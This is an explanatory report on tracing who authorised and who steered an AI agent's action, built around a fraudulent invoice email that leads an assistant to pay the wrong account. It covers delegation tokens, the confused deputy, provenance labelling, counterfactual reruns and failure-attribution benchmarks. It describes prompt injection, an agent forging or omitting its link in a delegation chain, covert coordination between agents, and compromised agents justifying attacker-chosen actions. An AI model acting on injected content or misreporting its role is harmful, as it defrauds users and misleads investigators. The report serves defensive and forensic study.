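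Many agent actions now happen without the user clicking to approve them. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts switched off. In August 2026 Anthropic made its automated check the default for new sessions on most of its plans. Under this default, a classifier, which is a model trained to sort safe actions from risky ones, reviews each action in the user's place. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment, so this is probably the safer arrangement. But the user's last recorded decision may then be the original request, made hours before the action. Goli recommends that the authorisation record show the decision, the version of the policy behind it, the relevant inputs and any required human approval, but most actions under the new default would have no human approval to record.

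## Can a token carry the chain from person to agent to sub-agent?

With delegation, the bank's entry for Ana's payment could read "sub-agent 3, for assistant 12, for ana". The bank needs evidence for each link in that chain, because any program could put those names in a request. Computer scientists worked out the logic of such chains around 1990, for networks of office workstations, and the tokens that services use today implement part of it.

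### "Speaks for", quoting and acting "for"

*Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) deals with requests that reach a server through several machines, some more trustworthy than others. Its authors wanted the server to be able to treat the source of a request as "Abadi working through a remote machine" rather than "Abadi". In their notation, "A says s" means that the server may attribute the statement s, such as a request to pay, to the principal A. They then define relations that let the server infer one principal's statement from another's.

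"A speaks for B", written A ⇒ B, means that whenever A says something, the guard may believe that B says it too. Computer systems use this relation constantly, because a person can only reach a program through a channel such as a keyboard, a network connection or an encryption key. When Ana's bank accepts her session secret, it treats the session as a channel that speaks for her. It infers "Ana says pay 8,400" from "the session says pay 8,400", whoever is using the session, which is how impersonation works.

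Quoting is much weaker. "A quoting B", written A | B, means that A says that B says something. The guard may infer only that A made the claim, since A "could be mistaken or lying". If the assistant tells the bank that Ana wants an invoice paid, the bank can be certain only that the assistant said so.

"B for A", or B acting for A, is delegation. It takes a statement from each of them:

- A says (B | A ⇒ B for A)
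- B | A says (B | A ⇒ B for A)

In the first statement, A allows requests in which B quotes A to count as requests from "B for A". In the second, B accepts this. Both have to consent because a request from "B for A" is supposed to come from both. B also has to quote A each time, so that B's ordinary requests aren't mistaken for delegated ones. A guard that holds both statements may then attribute a request to the assistant acting for Ana, but not to Ana alone.

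The owner of a resource can write access rules in these terms. In Lampson and colleagues' worked example, an accounting program can read a file if the program runs on an approved machine and acts for a particular user. Neither the program nor the user can read the file alone.

Longer chains are nested, so Ana's payment would come from "sub-agent for (assistant for Ana)". The brackets show that the assistant is passing on authority it holds from Ana. In "(sub-agent for assistant) for Ana", Ana herself would have granted authority to a sub-agent working for the assistant. The logic lets a guard infer the second form from the first, but not the reverse. A plain list of the three names would not distinguish the two forms.

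A guard cannot learn from any of this what Ana did or thought. Lampson and colleagues warn that when "A says s" holds, A "may not be present and may never have seen s". It means only that the guard can proceed as though A had uttered s. An investigator who reads "Ana says pay 8,400" as evidence that Ana chose the payment is drawing a conclusion the logic was not designed to support.

They also made each delegation lapse after about 30 minutes unless A renewed it. A workstation kept a temporary key for renewing the user's delegation and discarded the key when she logged out, so within half an hour the workstation could no longer act for her. For jobs that had to continue after logout, they suggested a single, always available "agent for the user" that would renew the jobs' credentials. They hadn't worked out the details and called it "a tricky exercise in balancing the demands of convenience,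 availability, and security". An assistant that pays invoices while Ana is in a meeting raises the same difficulty.

### The token for Ana's payment

The token exchange standard from Jones and colleagues turns "B for A" into fields of a token. Suppose Ana's bank runs an authorisation server that supports it. The chain could then build up like this:

1. Ana logs in at the bank and authorises the assistant. The server issues a token with Ana as its subject.
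2. The assistant sends that token back as the "subject token", together with an "actor token" that proves its own identity. The server checks both and issues a new token for Ana with the assistant as the actor.
3. The assistant hands the new token to the sub-agent, which repeats the exchange with an actor token of its own. The server issues a third token, for use at the bank's payment service.

The third token might contain the following fields, which the standard calls claims:

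```
{
  "iss": "login.bank.example",
  "aud": "payments.bank.example",
  "exp": 1796133840,
  "sub": "ana",
  "scope": "pay:suppliers",
  "act": {
    "sub": "sub-agent-3",
    "act": {
      "sub": "assistant-12"
    }
  }
}
```

The outer "sub" identifies the subject, whose rights the token carries. The outer "act" identifies the current actor, who is using those rights, and each "act" nested inside it identifies an earlier actor, so the chain runs from the sub-agent back to the assistant. The names and the scope are invented, since every service defines its own scopes.

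| Claim | Meaning here | May the payment service use it to decide on access? |
|---|---|---|
| iss, aud, exp | Issued by the bank's server, for its payment service, until 14:04 | Yes |
| sub | The rights are Ana's | Yes |
| scope | The token covers payments to suppliers | Yes |
| Outer act | The sub-agent is making the request | Yes |
| Inner act | The assistant acted earlier | No, this is history only |

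The last row reflects the standard's rule that earlier actors are "informational only" and that a service must leave them out of its access decisions. If the bank has learned that assistant 12 is easy to deceive, it can log the name and investigate later, but its payment service can't refuse the payment on the grounds that the name appears in the history. To prevent the payment for that reason, the bank would have to stop its authorisation server from issuing the token.

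The delegation history in the token also lacks detail. An "act" claim can only identify an actor. It can't include an expiry time or an intended recipient, so the inner claim doesn't show when the assistant held authority from Ana or how much of it. The standard doesn't specify whether a sub-agent that exchanges its token twice should appear twice. McGuinness (2026) writes in a draft proposal, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, that existing standards have no consistent way to classify actors. The bank therefore can't tell from the token whether "assistant-12" is a language model, a scheduled script or a person.

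The server needs a way to decide who may become an actor. Ana's first token can include a "may_act" claim that identifies the assistant, and the server can check this claim before allowing the exchange. This works for the assistant because it existed when Ana logged in. The sub-agent didn't exist yet, so the bank needs a more general policy on whether an assistant may pass Ana's authority to programs it creates during the task.

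### Each hop may narrow the rights

In a sound chain, authority can shrink at each hop but never grow. If R stands for the set of things a party may do, then:

R(sub-agent) ⊆ R(assistant) ⊆ R(Ana)

Ana is allowed to pay anyone and change the firm's address. She might let the assistant pay suppliers up to 10,000, and the assistant might let the sub-agent make one payment of 8,400. If the sub-agent could also change the address, nobody could trace that change back to a permission from Ana, because she never gave the assistant that right.

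Token exchange lets a client ask for a limited scope, and the server can issue a narrower token for the next service. Jones and colleagues suggest limited scopes and short lifetimes to protect against abuse, but they leave the policy to whoever runs the server and don't require the new token's rights to fit inside the old one's. A server can compare the two and refuse any added rights, but without that check it could grant whatever the sub-agent asks for.

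Some token formats enforce the rule mathematically. A macaroon, for example, starts with a code that the issuer computes from a secret key. To add a restriction c, the holder computes a new code from the old one,

s′ = HMAC(s, c)

and passes on only s′, along with the text of the restriction. HMAC is a keyed checksum that nobody can feasibly run backwards, so the next holder can add another restriction but can't recover s to remove this one. The issuer, who has the original key, can recompute the whole sequence and check it. An assistant could therefore narrow a macaroon for its sub-agent without contacting a server. The drawback for attribution is that no server learns of the hop, and the restriction doesn't show who added it.

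Narrowing also depends on somebody knowing what the task will need. Booth and colleagues ask how to grant an agent the least possible privilege when its actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". Ana's assistant decided during the task that it needed to read her mail. An operator who can't foresee such decisions will tend to grant the assistant broad rights, which can then be narrowed only at the last hop, where the job has become specific.

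South treats chains of delegation between agents as one use case and agents that work for several users as another. The token fits the second case badly because it has only one subject. If Ana and Ben both give instructions to an assistant in a shared conversation, somebody has to decide whose rights the assistant uses for each action.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for services to check the delegation itself. One token identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and a delegation token links the two and sets the limits of the agent's authority. The paper also proposes translating a user's plain-language instructions into access rules that software can enforce and auditors can read. This could turn "pay the outstanding supplier invoices" into a rule more precise than "pay:suppliers". But if the person or program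 doing the translation makes a mistake, the token will contain the wrong rule and still be valid.

### Proving which program is in the chain

The name "sub-agent-3" is of little use unless the program presenting it really is sub-agent 3. The sub-agent exists for about a minute, so a long-lived key pasted into a configuration file would be a poor way to prove its identity. Workload identity fits better because it uses short-lived certificates. Booth and colleagues list SPIFFE, a workload identity standard, and SPIRE, a program that implements it, as one way to identify and authenticate agents.

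A SPIFFE identity combines the domain of the organisation that vouches for the process with a path, such as vendor.example/assistant-12/sub-agent-3. The sub-agent could present this identity as its actor token when it asks the bank's server for the third token. SPIFFE would establish which process was asking, and token exchange would record that it was acting for Ana. A chain needs both, because a SPIFFE identity doesn't identify the user, and Ana's token alone doesn't prove who is holding it.

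The bank would still have to decide whether to accept identities that the assistant's vendor issues. Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (WIMSE), a working group at the IETF, deals with identities that have to work across systems. Its drafts include one for an "AI Identity Management System", which *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) counts among the main proposals for authorising agents.

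Engineers also haven't always been precise about whether a client identifier, the name OAuth gives to an application, refers to a piece of software or to one running instance of it. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes a joint session in November at which WIMSE and the IETF's OAuth group discussed these identifiers. The name "assistant-12" could refer to a product version that thousands of people use or to the single copy in Ana's browser. A bank deciding whether to trust the product might want the name to identify the version, but an investigator asking what happened at 14:03 needs it to identify the copy.

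The chain also continues inside the bank, where Ana's payment passes from a web server to a fraud check and then to the ledger. If these systems use service accounts to call each other, the later systems' logs may not show her name. With transaction tokens, a format from the OAuth group, a server in the organisation issues a short-lived signed token when a request enters. The token contains the user's identity, details of the request and a transaction identifier. The internal systems pass it along, so an investigator can match their logs by identifier instead of by time.

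Transaction tokens are meant for use within one trusted environment, so the bank would have to convert the token that arrives from outside. Part of the chain could get lost in that conversion. For example, Ana's name might reach the ledger without the sub-agent's. McGuinness points out that OAuth access tokens, transaction tokens and a third format have no consistent way of representing an actor.

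### Where the standards stand

In the United States, the main public project belongs to the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), the part of NIST that builds example systems from commercial products. In its February 2026 concept paper, Booth and colleagues proposed work on identifying agents, authorising them, linking them to the users who delegate to them and logging their actions. They also proposed tracking the prompts and data behind an action, which an access token doesn't record. The project starts with agents inside companies, where the operator controls both the agents and the systems they use. It may cover agents from untrusted outside sources later, so it won't immediately help a bank that receives requests from a customer's assistant.

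In a November conference talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, Galluzzo (2026) said the concept paper had received more than 600 formal responses. The project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now offers a summary of the comments and an online resource hub. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", where the concept paper used "AI".) The centre has replaced fixed comment periods with rolling feedback, and the project's status is still "soliciting comments". The centre plans to produce a practice guide with worked implementations.

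In the meantime, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines in September on protecting identity and access tokens from attackers. In October, it published Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), a follow-up to its August post about poor identity practices.

Several groups of engineers at the IETF are trying to strengthen the delegation history in token exchange. *SPICE-ACTOR-CHAINS* (2026), an April draft, says the standard has no agreed way to preserve and validate a delegation path across a sequence of exchanges. It would also define when the nested history becomes authoritative, which could let a bank act on the assistant's name. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), a June draft, sets out six profiles, or sets of stricter rules. Some differ in how much of the chain they disclose, from the whole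 chain to only the current actor. The draft also distinguishes "declared" chains from "verified" ones.

Two other proposals, developed independently, are both named AAuth. Flanagan (2026) explains in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* that Dick Hardt's version has become an input to work at the OpenID Foundation, while Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White's would extend OAuth. The OAuth group held online meetings in September, and scheduled more for October, to discuss whether OAuth's older assumptions still hold when software acts with less human involvement. Flanagan cautions that discussing a draft doesn't make it a standard. A company that builds on one of these proposals now may have to rebuild.

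The IETF's meeting in San Francisco from 14 to 20 November 2026 included a session on Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT). It was a "birds of a feather" session, where people interested in a problem discuss whether the IETF should take it on. The 90-minute agenda covered three use cases (an end user, cloud provisioning in a company, and the auditing of audio and text) and the difference between logging and auditing. A third of the time was for open discussion of the scope and a draft charter, and presentations of draft solutions were not allowed. People working on a common way to audit delegation were therefore still defining the problem nine months after NIST asked how to bind an agent's actions to a human authorisation.

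### What an intact chain proves

If all these pieces had existed and worked on the afternoon of Ana's payment, the bank could establish that its server had issued a token for Ana's rights, that the authority had passed through the assistant to the sub-agent, and that a supplier payment was within its scope. It could rule out Ben, whose name appears nowhere. It would also have a good answer if Ana claimed she had never connected an assistant to her account.

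That reply wouldn't be proof against Ana. In the system of Lampson and colleagues, the user's key signs the delegation. In token exchange, the server attests to it, so even a signed token proves only what the bank's server stated about her. The bank would have to go back to the login and the consent screen for evidence that she made the grant herself, and both have weaknesses.

The fraudster would still have the money. Ana had meant to authorize payments to the firm's real suppliers, but the token covered a kind of action, and the chain doesn't include the fraudster's email. A narrower token might not have helped. If the assistant had asked for permission to pay 8,400 to one specific account, it would have named the fraudster's account, and the chain would have recorded that Ana authorized exactly that payment.

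The relying service might not learn who Ana is, either. Flanagan notes that a service can verify an agent's authority without knowing who granted it, and the token exchange standard allows a token to identify its subject by a pseudonym. An investigator would then have to ask the issuer for the name. Hiding the person's name protects them from services that would otherwise link everything their agents do, but it makes attribution depend on the issuer's records and its willingness to share them.

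### When a hop omits or forges its part

The easiest way to break the chain is to skip a token exchange. If the assistant gives its own bearer token to the sub-agent, the sub-agent can use it directly with a payment service that accepts it. The bank then records the assistant as the current actor and has no record of the sub-agent. A developer may skip the exchange just to save work, without intending to hide the sub-agent.

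An agent can also ask for an exchange and send only Ana's token, with no actor token. Jones and colleagues note in an example that delegation is impossible in that case, so if the server agrees, it issues an impersonation token and neither agent appears in the record. Even when the agent sends both tokens, the server can choose whether to issue one that names both parties. The bank can't detect an omission by inspecting the token, because a chain with a missing link looks the same as one that was always shorter. The bank could refuse tokens that have no actor, but Ana's own requests may have none either.

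Forgery is harder when the server signs its tokens. An agent that rewrites "assistant-12" as "assistant-13" invalidates the signature, so to forge the name it would have to deceive the server or take it over. The standard leaves the details of validation to each deployment, so a server might check that Ana's token and an actor token are both genuine without checking whether they belong together. An attacker who had stolen one of each could then obtain a token in which an innocent program appears to be acting for Ana. A "may_act" claim would prevent this if the server enforced it, and so would requiring the actor to prove that it holds a private key.

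A dishonest server could write any history, because the inner "act" claim carries no signature from the assistant. The payment service has only the server's word that the assistant took part. In the 1992 terms, the server is quoting the assistant. This is tolerable when the bank runs the server itself, but more troubling when a chain crosses several companies, each with its own server, because the last server vouches for hops it may know about only from the other servers.

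Revocation has a similar gap. Token exchange doesn't tie the new token closely to the old one, so if Ana noticed the fraud and cancelled the assistant's token, the sub-agent's might remain valid until it expired. The standard's example uses a token that lasts one minute, which limits the damage but means an agent has to keep requesting new ones.

An investigator who suspects a missing or false link can compare the bank's log with the authorisation server's record of exchanges, if the server keeps one. That record would show which tokens the server accepted before it issued the one the bank received. The investigator could then detect that somebody had exchanged Ana's token without an actor token, but not that a sub-agent had used the assistant's token without contacting the server.

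The hardest case is one where the assistant makes the payment itself but signs as the sub-agent. The assistant creates the sub-agent, may run on the same machine and may be able to read its key, so it could do this with every signature valid. Lampson and colleagues met the same problem with machines that load programs. They concluded that anyone who trusts a machine to run a program must also trust it to report correctly which program it is running.

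## Who originated the action when something the agent read steered it?

Even a perfect chain of tokens for Ana's payment would lead back only to Ana. The fraudster chose the bank account but did so by sending an email, so they would not appear in the chain. If an action's originator is the party whose instruction or content brought it about, this payment had at least two originators, but the bank's log lists only Ana.

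Security engineers had a name for this kind of failure decades before anyone built an AI agent.

### The compiler and the billing file

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) recounts an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler was stored in a directory called SYSX.

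Tymshare's engineers also wanted statistics on which language features people used. They had the compiler write these to a file called STAT in the directory SYSX, and gave the compiler a licence to write to any file in that directory. The billing records were in the same directory, in a file called BILL. One customer learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the file for the debugging output. When the compiler tried to open BILL, the operating system checked the compiler's licence and allowed it, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

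Hardy asks who was to blame and can't find a faulty line of code. The part of the compiler that wrote debugging output was correct when written and became wrong only when someone later added the licence. Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler running "with authority stemming from two sources". It had the customer's authority for the debugging output and its own for the statistics, and it had no way to specify to the operating system which one to use for a particular file.

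The engineers first added a system call that let the compiler choose between its two authorities. A request to open BILL on the customer's authority would then fail. But some applications needed more than two authorities, and the rules kept growing. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry permission to write to it. Customers would give the compiler a capability for their output file instead of a name, and a customer who had no capability for BILL couldn't make the compiler write to it.

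### The same failure in plain language

Ana's assistant is also a confused deputy. It has her authority to make payments, and it reads text from anyone who has her address. At Tymshare the customer supplied a file name, and in Ana's office the fraudster supplied an account number. In both cases, a program with the necessary authority acted on a detail supplied by someone without that authority.

Every credential behind Ana's payment, including a full set of delegation tokens, would pass inspection, but the record would still be wrong about who originated the choice of account. Credentials establish who may request a payment. They don't identify the source of the account number, which in this case was something the agent read.

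Plain language makes this harder to fix than file names did. Tymshare's compiler received the file name in a known place, so a programmer could attach the right authority to it. A language model receives its standing instructions, Ana's request and the email as one sequence of text, and has to work out from the wording which parts to act on. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) argue in *SoK*, a survey of agent security, that no filter can recognise every injection because models mix instructions and data. A filter that catches most injections can still be useful, but an investigator can't assume that it caught them all.

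*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) separates injections that make an agent use an extra tool from those that only change the details of a step it was going to take anyway. According to the paper, the second kind is harder to stop. The fraud against Ana was of this kind, and taking tools away from the assistant wouldn't have helped, because she did want it to pay a supplier. The paper also cites a reported flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker use an email to extract sensitive information without the user clicking on anything.

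Content can mislead an agent without anyone intending it to. *TRACE* (2026) plants faults in its test cases, including an out-of-date instruction file for paying vendors. The file gives $50,000 as the limit for sending invoices through ordinary accounts payable, but the current limit is $25,000, so the agent misroutes a $45,000 invoice. Whoever should have updated the file helped cause the error, and may have left the company long ago.

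Users sometimes deliberately let the content an agent reads determine what it does. If Ana tells the assistant to complete the to-do list in a shared file, whoever last edited the file decides what the assistant does, with her permission. The defence proposed by He and colleagues excludes such cases for this reason. An investigator therefore needs to know how the content influenced the agent and how much influence the user had allowed.

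Hardy's remedy partly applies to agents. Tran and colleagues propose that an authority outside the agent issue narrow capabilities for each task, specifying a destination, a type of data and a purpose. This could enforce a rule that the assistant pays only accounts Ana has registered. But printers sometimes change banks, and somebody would then have to issue a new capability and might well get the account number from an email.

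### Labelling everything the agent reads

If nobody prevented the payment, an investigator has to trace what steered it. One way is to use a provenance record, kept while the agent was running, that shows which inputs each piece of data or decision came from. To create this record, software labels every input with its source on arrival and carries the labels through to the tool call. Shi and colleagues propose labelling inputs as they enter the system, carrying the labels through the agent's planning, checking them when the agent asks for permission to act, and logging each transition. Tran and colleagues would also check labels each time data passes from one agent to another.

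In an ordinary program, these labels can be precise. Suppose a script takes the amount from an invoice and the account number from Ana's supplier register. Its code shows where each value came from, so the account number gets only the register's label.

A language model has no comparable path to follow. It computes each word of its output from all the text before it, and no one can reliably read off from that calculation which parts mattered. The safe rule is to give the output every label in the context:

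L(output) = L(request) ∪ L(register) ∪ L(email)

After the assistant opens the fraudster's email, everything it writes carries the email's label, including a legitimate payment to the electricity company, the message to the sub-agent, and any notes it saves for next week. Reading those notes then labels next week's work as well. If the assistant has read 200 emails, the record of the payment will correctly list 200 possible influences, which does little to narrow the search.

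Matching exact values can help narrow down which content steered an action. If the account number on the payment form appears in one email and nowhere else, the investigator has a strong lead. This method fails when content influences a decision without leaving recognisable words in the output. *Counterfactual Likelihood Tests for Indirect Influence in Private Reasoning Channels* (2026) compares ways of detecting whether one role's private text affected what another role wrote, with the text either visible or hidden by a mask. Checking for overlapping word sequences gave a detection rate of 64% without the mask and 54% with it, which barely separates the two conditions. Planted nonsense strings were no use because the models never repeated them. Comparing the likelihood of the output after the real text and after altered text separated the conditions much better, with rates of 54.4% without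 the mask and 13.6% with it.

Another option is to separate planning from reading. A system called CaMeL makes the agent fix its plan before it sees any outside content, so each value filled in later can keep its own label. If Ana's assistant had planned to "pay the printer using the account number found in the mail", the label on that value would have pointed to the fraudster. But this approach makes the agent less flexible. In tests by He and colleagues, CaMeL completed about 20% fewer legitimate tasks and used about five times as many tokens, the chunks of text that vendors charge for.

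### Running the task again without the email

Labels show what could have influenced the payment. To find out what did, an investigator can put the assistant back to the moment before it chose an account, remove the email and run it again. This is a counterfactual test, and for an action *a* it estimates

effect of the content = P(*a* | request, content) − P(*a* | request)

Suppose the assistant pays the fraudster's account in 90% of reruns with the email and in none without it. The effect is 0.90 − 0 = 0.90, so the email made nearly all the difference.

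The answer depends on how the investigator describes the action. Suppose the description is "pays the printer's invoice, to whatever account". The assistant might do that in 94% of reruns with the email and 92% without it, so the email's effect is only 0.02. Ana's request caused the payment, and the email caused it to go to the wrong account. A log entry that merges these into one event will be wrong about the cause of at least one of them.

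*CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities, as do He and colleagues. This difference reveals steering even when the action stays rare. If an email raised the chance that an agent would pay an invoice twice from 0.00001 to 0.01, the plain difference would be just under 0.01, but the difference in natural logarithms would be about 6.9.

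Kim and colleagues calculate the influence of the user's request in the same way, by removing the request and keeping everything else. The request usually has the larger influence on a sensitive action when an agent behaves normally, but a piece of outside content does after a successful injection. For speed, they calculate both influences on a smaller model than the one that acted, relying on earlier findings that influence carries over between models. That may be good enough for a warning system, but an investigator would be presenting evidence about the smaller model rather than the one that acted.

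*AgentSentry* (2026) varies both things at once. It combines the original request or a neutral one with the original content or a cleaned version, which makes four conditions. For Ana's payment, the chance of paying the fraudster's account might look like this:

| | Email as received | Email without the new bank details |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's request | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Neutral request | 0.30 | 0.00 |

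With these invented numbers, the email could sometimes produce a payment that nobody had asked for, but Ana's request tripled the chance.

What counts as "cleaned" matters a great deal. He and colleagues rewrite outside content so that it keeps its facts but no longer gives instructions. For instance, "You should send the report" becomes a statement that the text recommends sending it. Their defence blocked every standard attack in their tests. But the harmful part of Ana's email was a false fact. A version that neutrally reported the supplier's "new" account number might still lead the assistant to use it, and the investigator would then wrongly conclude that the email had made little difference.

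A large effect doesn't show that anything improper happened, either. If the real printer had changed banks and written to Ana about it, removing that email would also have changed the payment. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Is Not Authority*, tested this with 24 matched cases, such as a transfer to Alice. In one version, the user gives Alice's account number, and in another, the agent gets it from a legitimate banking tool. The transfer is the same and equally authorised in both, but using the tool moved the influence score towards "attack" in all 24 cases. On average, using the tool moved the score further than changing the action to one the user hadn't authorised.

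Ahad and colleagues also tested He and colleagues' defence on these cases. It blocked 47.1% of the authorised actions and 36.3% of the unauthorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. These results show that an investigator who has found what steered an action still has to check whether the user permitted the action. The cases were built to be difficult, so the figures don't predict how often the defence would fail in an office.

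### Where reruns mislead

Suppose the fraudster had also attached a fake invoice with the same account number, and that either document alone would persuade the assistant 88% of the time, while both together would persuade it 90% of the time. Removing the email lowers the probability from 90% to 88%, and so does removing the invoice. Each document therefore appears to have an effect of only two percentage points, although removing both lowers the probability to zero.

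The opposite mistake occurs when two things cause a failure only in combination. Removing either one prevents the failure, so each appears fully responsible and the effects add up to about twice the total. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, handles this with Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages what each factor adds across all the possible combinations of the others. For Ana's two documents, the calculation is

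½ × (0.88 − 0) + ½ × (0.90 − 0.88) = 0.45

for each, which adds up to the full 0.90. Shah tested the method on made-up causal models with known answers, including one in which two steps had to fail together. It gave them 0.44 and 0.45 and gave an irrelevant step roughly zero. That is a check on the arithmetic more than on real agents. The number of combinations also doubles with every document, so 20 emails have over a million, and in practice an investigator can only sample them. For Ana's case, it would be simpler to remove everything from one sender at once.

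Random sampling is another source of error. An assistant that pays the fraudster 90% of the time won't pay in about one rerun out of ten even when nothing has changed, so a single rerun proves little. Even if 20 reruns without the email produce no fraudulent payment, the true rate could still be as high as about 14%. Subtler influences take far more reruns to detect. Reliably telling a 30% chance from a 20% chance takes roughly 300 reruns with the influence and 300 without it. *ReplayRCA* (2026) adds a placebo, which puts the agent's original action back at the same step and lets the agent continue from there. Any change in outcome that also appears with the placebo comes from chance or from the rerun itself.

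The rerun may also fail to recreate the original situation. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved and restored 24 states of a test environment whose tools sometimes failed at random. The restored copies matched the saved data exactly but behaved differently from the live run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshot had left out the environment's position in its sequence of random numbers. All the copies had this defect and behaved alike, so comparing them with one another would not have exposed it. Restoring the position removed the differences.

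That experiment didn't use a language model, and the final result was the same in every run, so it doesn't show how often this would change an investigator's conclusion. Real agents are also harder to restore. Shah points out that vendor-hosted models can give different answers to the same input even on their most predictable setting. Investigators also can't repeat a payment 300 times at a real bank, so they have to build a mock bank.

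Long tasks make the comparison doubtful. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), researchers removed the action that a web agent had originally chosen and let it continue. At the next step, the new run chose the same action as the original in only 28% of pairs, and the two runs were already on quite different pages. If removing an email early in a long task changes the outcome, the email may have caused the original outcome, or the runs may simply have diverged.

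He and colleagues avoid this drift by keeping the agent's earlier actions fixed and rerunning only the next decision. But the earlier actions may already contain what the agent took from the email. If the assistant wrote "the printer's new account is …" in its notes, deleting the email but keeping the notes will leave the payment unchanged. Kim and colleagues had to blank out the agent's later reasoning along with the injection, since that reasoning can lead the model to attempt the same action again.

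Ana's sub-agent is an extreme case because it never read the email. An investigator who reran the sub-agent alone would see no effect from the email. The rerun has to start from the assistant's decision, which the investigator first has to find.

### Finding the agent and the step

Most research on identifying which of several agents made a decision comes from developers trying to fix systems that failed without any fraud. The Who&When benchmark (2025), which set the usual form of the task, contains 184 logs of failed runs. Each log is labelled with the agent responsible and the decisive step, meaning the earliest step whose correction alone would have made the run succeed. A language model judge reads the log and tries to identify both.

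The judges did badly at first. Shah reports a best accuracy of about 14% for finding the step. *AgenTracer* reports that even reasoning models generally score below 10%, but that a small model trained for the task beat large commercial models by up to 18 percentage points.

Part of the difficulty lay in the logs, which contained what the agents had written but not what they had been given to read. A log of that kind for Ana's payment would include the assistant's message to the sub-agent but not the email. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, estimate that developers couldn't reliably find the cause in at least 21% of the Who&When cases from the outputs alone. They built a successor, TraceElephant, from 220 failures in three agent systems, with complete inputs and a working copy of each system for reruns. Their results, for judges that also had the correct answer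 to the task, were:

| Evidence available to the judge | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Full record, including inputs | 66% | 30% |
| Full record and reruns | 67% | 33% |

Recording the inputs helped far more than rerunning the system. When the judges weren't given the correct answer, which an investigator often won't have, their accuracy on the full record fell to 59% for identifying the agent and 26% for identifying the step. Stronger models have appeared since these tests, so today's judges may do better.

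People also don't always agree on the right answer. Chen and colleagues had experts label each failure independently before settling the doubtful cases together, and the experts agreed less often about which step was at fault than about which agent was. The answer also depends on how fault is defined. Chen and colleagues blame the point at which failure became inevitable, so if Ana's firm had a third agent whose job was to check account numbers, and it let this one through, they would blame the checker. Someone looking for the earliest mistake would blame the assistant for trusting the email. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) drops the idea of a single correct answer and records several annotators' choices with their reasons.

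*Who&When Pro* (2026) avoids the disagreement by creating failures whose cause is already known. Its pipeline replays the beginning of a successful run exactly, inserts one error and lets the run continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), which uses the benchmark, *Who&When Pro* keeps only errors that turned success into failure. It contains 12,326 such runs from 15 agent frameworks, covering 18 types of error.

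In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) found that these planted errors can be easy to spot from superficial cues. On 311 runs of a text-game agent, three general-purpose models found the faulty step 56–59% of the time. A simple word-counting classifier found it in every run. The classifier looked at each step in isolation and couldn't check it against earlier ones, so it must have relied on the wording of the planted errors. In all but one of these runs, the agent's written reasoning also stopped right after the error. Judges trained on the labels scored almost 100%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps.

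Natural failures are a better test of an investigation tool than planted errors. On AFTraj, a benchmark that contains both kinds, a similar word classifier found 65.7% of planted errors but only 20.0% of natural ones. GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of the planted errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. The natural failures came from a different mix of tasks, which may explain some of the gap. Still, a company that chose a tool by its score on planted errors could easily choose one that is worse at finding natural failures.

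Pakhomov and Nijkamp object to finding causes by reading, because a judge with only a finished transcript can't distinguish something that caused a failure from something that happened alongside it. They want anyone who blames part of an agent's history to rerun the agent from a saved state with that part changed, or to use a method already checked against such reruns. In a survey of 41 papers on agent failures, they found at most three that continued the same agent from a restored state.

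Some causes may not appear in any transcript. Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* that agents could coordinate through messages that look harmless even to someone who can read all of them. They describe threats that they expect, most of which nobody has yet seen in practice.

These benchmarks also don't identify the fraudster, because their labels cover only agents and steps, not whoever wrote what an agent read. In Ana's case, a judge with a perfect score would report that the assistant went wrong when it accepted the new account number. The investigator would then know where to start the reruns.

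### Asking the agent

It would be much quicker to ask the assistant why it used that account. The answer might be true, but the assistant would write it after the event. If the email is still in its context, the text that misled the assistant about the payment can also shape its explanation. He et al. call self-explanation unsafe for this reason, because a compromised model can justify what the attacker wanted, but they don't measure how often this happens.

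Reasoning that the assistant wrote before the payment is better evidence, because it may have contributed to the payment. But Kim and colleagues observe that when an agent makes a malicious tool call, the reasoning before it typically justifies the call, so an auditor might read a sensible paragraph about a supplier changing banks and see nothing wrong.

Agents may also be poor at noticing their own mistakes. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which researchers took false claims from a model's own reasoning and presented them, word for word, as coming from a user, a tool or a memory. This raised the rate at which models explicitly corrected the claims by 23 to 93 percentage points. The experiment used single claims in maths and logic problems, but an assistant reviewing several hours of its own work could have the same weakness.

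In the opinion piece *An agent's account of what it did is not a record*, Neely (2026), a consultant, advises companies to build proper records before the first complaint, because afterwards they will have only the agent's version. As an example of a better record, Neely describes a demonstration in which software outside the model enforced a $25 limit on refunds. It allowed an $18 refund and blocked a $40 one, regardless of the model's reasoning.

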